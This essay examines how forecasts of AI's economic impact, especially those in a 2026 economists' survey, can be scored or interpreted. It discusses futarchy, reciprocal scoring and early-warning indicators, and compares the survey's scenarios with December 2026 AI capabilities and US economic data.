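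In the 2026 survey, the growth forecasts for "2030" end a year before the scenarios' date. They can therefore reflect only the earlier stages of the progress the scenarios describe, along with whatever else happens during those stages.

### Ten million lost jobs

In the abstract of the 2026 survey, Karger and colleagues attribute around 10 million lost US jobs by 2050 to AI if progress is rapid. The economists' median forecast of labor force participation in 2050 is 59.2% with slow progress and 55.0% with rapid progress. The researchers attribute the 4.2-point difference to AI because they treat the slow forecast as the result of aging and other trends that have little to do with AI. The United States has about 270 million civilians aged 16 and over living outside institutions, and 4.2% of them is about 11 million, which the researchers round down.

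They caution in a footnote that worlds with rapid progress probably differ in other ways from worlds with slow progress, so the gap is not "a cleanly identified causal effect of AI capabilities alone". They also think the figure is conservative, because the population will grow.

"Lost jobs" only loosely describes what the economists forecast. The participation rate counts people who are looking for work, so it falls when someone retires early on the profits from AI shares, but not when someone loses a job to AI and keeps applying for others. Adding the economists' unemployment forecasts (5% with slow progress and 6% with rapid) widens the gap to about 12 million fewer people with jobs under rapid progress, but nobody asked the economists how many of the 12 million would have left work by choice.

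The estimate also depends on how the researchers weighted the economists. They gave more weight to experienced and North American economists, whom the sample underrepresented. This lowered the rapid forecast for 2050 from 58% to 55%, a drop of about 8 million people. The slow forecast presumably fell too. If it fell by as much as the unconditional forecast (1.7 points), the weighting added 3 or 4 million to the estimate.

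Some of the effect may come from policy. Several respondents wrote that rapid progress would make a universal basic income inevitable. The median economist thought that paying every adult $1,000 a month would lower labor force participation by 2 points in 2030. If an economist expected such a payment under rapid progress but not under slow progress, it would account for almost half of a 4.2-point gap between the two forecasts. AI would still be an indirect cause, but the drop would also depend on whether Congress approved the payment.

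### Asking for the effect directly

Forecasters face the same problem when they compare the future with and without a policy. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster who is sure that mandates save lives might still predict more deaths if the government imposes one, because governments impose mandates when many people are dying. The paper proposes asking what would happen if the policy took effect immediately, with everything else unchanged, and comparing the answer with a forecast that assumes no such policy.

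The 2026 survey has six questions of this kind. Karger and colleagues told respondents to estimate each policy's effect in isolation and to ignore the conditions under which a government might adopt it. One policy would give workers displaced by automation up to $25,000 a year for two years of retraining, counseling and relocation. The median economist thought this would add 0.1 percentage points to annual growth and 0.5 points to labor force participation by 2030. If AI progress was rapid, the estimates were 0.2 points for growth and 1 point for participation. Of the economists, 72% supported the policy and 20% opposed it.

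Another policy would guarantee a federal job at $15 an hour or more to any adult who wanted one. The median economist expected it to have no effect on growth but to raise participation by 1 or 2 points, depending on the AI scenario, which was the largest increase from any of the six policies. Yet only 14% of economists supported it, compared with 57% of the public, so economists evidently don't judge policies by growth and participation alone.

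Unlike the differences between the AI scenarios, these answers estimate causal effects, though they may not be accurate. If Congress created a job guarantee tomorrow, nobody could observe what 2030 would have been like without it, so nobody could score the estimate directly. Even the outcome with a policy in place is unlikely to be observed, because adoption is unlikely. Economists' median estimates of the chance that the United States would adopt a given policy by the end of 2026 ranged from under 1% for the job guarantee to 15% for a large federal AI program.

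Similar wording would not work well for AI progress itself. A respondent can imagine Congress passing a bill next week with everything else unchanged, but rapid AI progress by 2030 requires years of investment, chip production and political tolerance, and it is hard to describe a world that had the progress without them.

### Markets that bet on decisions

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued for using prediction markets to choose between policies, a system he calls futarchy. Traders bet on an outcome in two markets, one assuming the government adopts a policy and one assuming it doesn't. If the prices imply a better outcome with the policy, the government adopts it. Once the decision is public, the organizers refund every bet in the market for the option not taken. The attraction is that traders, unlike most people who give advice, lose money if they are wrong.

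Hanson's favored test was to set up markets on the share prices of Fortune 500 companies, conditional on whether the chief executive left in the next quarter (Open Philanthropy, 2014). He guessed that this would cost about $1 million. A departure is easy to verify and its consequences appear quickly, so the business press could see whether the markets worked.

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, objects that such prices show correlation rather than causation. Suppose traders think Tesla would do slightly better without Elon Musk, but have heard a rumor that the chair of the board hates Musk and wants to ruin him. Firing him would suggest that the rumor was true and that more damage to the company was coming. The share price conditional on firing him could then be lower even though traders believe firing him would help. Anders_H had already made the general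 point in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015).

Letting the market make the decision doesn't necessarily help. In one of Dynomight's examples, traders bet on two coins, and the organizers flip only the coin with the higher price. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails, and traders may find out which before the market closes. Coin A is the better bet on present knowledge. But a trader can pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if coin B lands heads. If traders learn that coin B always lands heads, its price rises, the organizers flip it, and the ticket earns 10 cents. If they learn that it always lands tails, its price collapses, the organizers flip coin A instead, and the trader gets the 90 cents back. The trader can't lose, so coin B trades far above coin A. This happened when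 someone ran the example as a real market.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that the prices in this example are badly biased, but argues that the bias arises only when new information comes out after traders set a price and before someone decides. To prevent this, he proposes letting insiders trade freely, so that prices already include what they know, and having the organizers announce the moment of decision just before it comes. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the market can offer "wait" as a third option at each step.

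In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also proposes that a government using such markets should randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted. Because chance decides these rejections, they should give a less biased picture of what happens without the change. A reader replied that this works only if traders bet specifically on the random rejections, since most rejected proposals will still have been rejected for a reason. The reader seems to be right, and Hanson acknowledges that his scheme leaves a possible bias in the estimates for accepted changes.

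The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both agree that a conditional price can differ from a causal estimate, and that randomizing the decision would remove the difference. They disagree about how often the difference would matter in a well-run market, and there have been too few such markets to tell.

Whether a conditional forecast about AI can show cause depends on the condition. A company could announce that it will decide on Friday whether to release a model, let its own staff trade, and follow Hanson's rules. A market on catastrophe conditional on an international pause in AI development would be much harder to interpret. Governments would be most likely to agree to a pause after something frightening had happened, so traders might expect more danger with a pause than without one, even if they all thought pausing would help. For a condition like rapid AI progress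 by 2030, nobody can choose whether it happens or assign the outcome at random.

### When a forecast never comes due

Researchers can test a conditional forecast only if its condition holds. Economists gave rapid progress by 2030 an average probability of 14%, which implies an 86% chance that nobody will ever be able to score their forecasts for that scenario.

This also weakens the incentive to answer carefully, because forecasters who think a scenario is improbable expect little added penalty for a careless answer. Suppose a scoring rule penalizes forecasters by the square of their error. An economist who believes growth would average 5% with rapid progress, but writes 3.3% to look sensible, adds 1.7² = 2.9 to the expected penalty if the scenario happens. If the scenario has a 14% chance of happening, the expected increase is 0.4.

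The 2026 survey had no such charge. Karger and colleagues paid experts by the hour and promised ten $500 prizes for the most insightful written explanations. This may well produce better reasoning, but it doesn't reward accuracy.

People may also disagree about whether the condition has been met. To score the survey's scenario forecasts, someone would have to convene a real version of its imaginary panel at the end of 2030. If the economy were booming then, some panelists might take that as a sign that AI progress had been rapid, which would make the economists' forecasts for that scenario look more accurate than they were. The survey's instructions also included the results of an earlier survey, in which 361 experts had expected 22% of panelists to choose "rapid", and this may have pulled some answers toward that figure.

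Forecasts of extinction are even harder to test. If AI causes extinction, nobody will be left to check the forecasts, and if it doesn't, survival will be only weak evidence about who was right. In their final forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute's debate project, the skeptics gave a 99.88% chance of no existential catastrophe by 2100, and the concerned group gave 80%. Reaching 2100 without one would therefore favor the skeptics by a likelihood ratio of only 1.25 to 1.

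### Scoring what comes sooner

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes tracking a distant outcome through clusters of early-warning signs, each of which can be clearly confirmed or ruled out soon. In one example, AI displaces large numbers of office workers by about 2040. Experts in 2015 nominated three early signs of this outcome. The researchers had asked for signs that were closely related to the outcome but not to each other, so that each would add new information.

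Questions that resolve sooner do expose mistakes. The biosecurity forecasters who expected language models to help novices in the laboratory found out within months that they had been far too confident. The link between a near-term sign and a distant outcome is itself a conditional judgment, and it is much harder to check. A forecaster might predict every sign correctly and still be wrong about what the signs mean for 2100. The trees study also found that most near-term signs would change people's minds very little. The online question series taken from the work of McCaslin and colleagues ends in July 2100.

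The 2026 survey includes five short-term questions, with 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for each.

| Question | Period |
|---|---|
| US unemployment rate | March 2026 |
| US inflation | Year to March 2026 |
| Growth in real GDP | Fourth quarter of 2025 to fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Growth in labor productivity | Fourth quarter of 2025 to fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Annual recurring revenue of the largest AI-focused company | End of December 2026 |

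These five questions can show whether the people with unusual views about AI are at least good at ordinary forecasting. But the unemployment and inflation questions covered only the next few months, and answering them well mostly requires knowing the latest figures. The revenue question is the most relevant to AI. OpenAI's recurring revenue was $10 billion in June 2025, and someone who expected AI to spread slowly should have forecast less growth from there than someone who expected a boom. None of the five questions is conditional, so they can't show whether someone who forecasts well in ordinary times would also forecast well during rapid AI progress.

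### Rewarding people for predicting each other

If an outcome won't be known for decades, researchers can score forecasters against one another. In reciprocal scoring, they split people with good forecasting records into two teams, and each person earns more the closer they come to the other team's median forecast. The idea is that someone who expects the other team to be careful and well informed should also expect its median to be close to the truth, so their best strategy is to forecast as accurately as they can.

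Karger and colleagues (2021) tested this on 1,284 members of the public, who forecast ten outcomes less than four weeks away, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They told one randomly chosen group that the five most accurate forecasters would win $100 each. They offered another group the same prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and awarded the prizes by lottery in a control group.

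| Reward | Median error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Closeness to the truth | −0.53 |
| Superforecasters, closeness to the truth | −0.87 |

Errors are in standard deviations, with the control group's average set to zero. Rewarding people for predicting the superforecasters' answers worked as well as rewarding them for predicting the truth, and both worked better than a lottery. On a second measure, which used all five percentiles people gave, aiming for the truth was slightly better (−0.61 against −0.51). The lottery result is a mild reason to worry about surveys that don't reward accuracy, though experts who spend eight hours on a survey presumably care more about their answers than people paid $5.

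The researchers then used the method on questions that nobody could settle. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records estimated how many COVID-19 deaths each of 13 US policies or combinations of policies would prevent. The teams had no contact with each other but ranked the policies very similarly (correlation of 0.83). They estimated that the best combination, a mask mandate with free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, would prevent over 40,000 deaths in 2020.

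Agreement among the forecasters doesn't show that they were accurate, though. Their median estimate of US COVID-19 deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but there had been almost 317,000 by the end of September. Later research supported some of their policy ranking, such as the low ranks they gave contact tracing and bans on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave little support to their ranking of a stay-at-home order as the best single policy, although the order they considered was stricter than most real ones.

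The method could go wrong more easily with AI. In the researchers' model, a forecaster cares to some degree $\alpha$ about being right and to some degree $\pi$ about winning the prize. The best forecast to submit is then

$$f = \frac{\alpha\,E[\theta] + \pi\,E[\bar f\,]}{\alpha + \pi}$$

where $\theta$ is the truth and $\bar f$ is what the others will say. If people expect the others to be right on average, the two expectations are equal and honesty pays. But suppose a worried forecaster thinks the risk of catastrophe is 20%, expects the other team to say 1%, and cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth. The best answer to submit is (20 + 9 × 1) / 10 = 2.9%. The debate project suggests that this is a realistic case, since two groups of capable people argued for two months and stayed more than a hundredfold apart.

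Private information is another problem, because a forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't has an incentive to leave it out. Karger and colleagues reply that with large teams someone else will usually know it too. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This assumes that their chances are independent, which works for an obscure article but not for an unreleased AI model that everyone outside the company will miss. After the COVID-19 tournament, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, although they described the differences as small.

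Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock still see a use for the method on existential risk. They suggest pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one, so that forecasters get some feedback within days. They call the resulting scores a silver standard, and say researchers should trust them only where they demonstrably reduce noise or bias, or help predict events that can be checked. This caution seems justified, because reciprocal scores can show how well skeptics understand the people who are worried, but not which group is right.

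### The scenarios in December 2026

People can compare the scenarios with real AI systems before 2030. A little over a year after the survey began, some of the wording already looks out of date, and different areas of AI seem to fit different scenarios.

In software, the slow scenario has AI completing about half of the freelance jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. AI can very probably do more than that already. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes moving about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. The moderate scenario has AI completing almost all freelance jobs of up to five days, so AI would have to be more reliable as well as able to handle longer jobs. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that Anthropic's best public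 model scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a project's maintainers would accept AI-written changes. The test's tasks aren't freelance jobs, and human programmers also have changes turned down, but the score suggests that AI can't yet complete "almost all" such jobs.

Research has moved further. In the slow scenario, AI systems rarely produce new and workable solutions to difficult problems, which is no longer true in mathematics or cryptography. In September 2026, Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, though a mathematician disputes how much of the credit is OpenAI's. That result fits the rapid scenario's description of AI collapsing years of research into days, weeks or months. But the rapid scenario also includes advances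 such as bespoke cancer cures and materials that revolutionize energy storage, which a proof about fluids does not provide.

| Wording | Scenario | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of 8-hour freelance coding jobs | Slow | Very probably met |
| Almost all freelance coding jobs of up to 5 days | Moderate | Not shown |
| No freelance software engineer can outperform AI | Rapid | Not shown |
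| AI rarely solves difficult problems in new ways | Slow | No longer true in mathematics and cryptography |
| Years of research take days, weeks or months | Rapid | Met for some mathematical problems |
| Game-changing technologies such as cancer cures | Rapid | Not shown |
| Robots do the dishes in some, any US, or any home | Slow, moderate, rapid | Not tested by results in software or mathematics |

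The survey's rule that the computing must cost no more than a professional's pay for the same time could also cause arguments. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, or almost $1,700 an hour, which few cryptographers earn. The attack doesn't count if "the same time" means the model's 60 hours, but it probably does if the phrase means the months or years that people might have needed. Costs are falling quickly, so this dispute may disappear by 2030, but the panel will have to settle others like it.

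If AI in 2030 is superhuman at mathematics, very good at software and clumsy with dishes, panelists could reasonably vote for any of the three scenarios. Most of the economists' forecasts would then depend on a vote that reflects how the panelists weigh robotics against mathematics more than what AI can do.

### Why two years of economic data settle so little

The latest US figures seem to fit different scenarios. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, November 2026) reports annualized growth well above the 3.3% that the median economist forecast under rapid AI progress. But *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026) reports a rise in output per hour over the past year that is close to the 2.0% economists forecast under slow AI progress and far from the 3.2% they forecast under rapid progress.

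Fast growth in one quarter can be consistent with the economists' forecasts. Part of the growth comes from companies building data centers, which counts toward GDP at the time of construction whether or not the AI makes anyone more productive. The forecasts are also five-year averages. One quarter is a twentieth of that period, so a quarter at 4.3% instead of the recent 2.4% raises the average by only about 0.1 points.

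*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) finds that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. An earlier version put the decline at 13%. This looks like an early and growing effect of AI, but something else may have reduced hiring in the same occupations. In reviewing the earlier evidence, Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study that found a similar decline among young workers, with no strong link to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. The total participation rate, which the economists forecast, also moves slowly and mostly with the age of the population.

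Even five years of growth data would be weak evidence of which scenario had happened. The economists' combined forecasts for 2025 to 2029 average about 3.3% growth with rapid progress, with a standard deviation of 1.98 points, and about 2.3% without it, with a standard deviation of 1.36 points. If both forecasts are treated as normal distributions, average growth of 3.3% is slightly more likely without rapid progress, because the forecast with rapid progress is spread over a wider range. Growth of 5% would be about three times as likely with rapid progress as without it, which would raise a 14% probability of rapid progress to about 35%.

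The same spread makes the rapid forecasts hard to refute if the panel does choose that scenario. The median economist's 10th-to-90th percentile range for growth is 1.2% to 5.5%, and US growth over five years has almost always fallen within that range since 1980.
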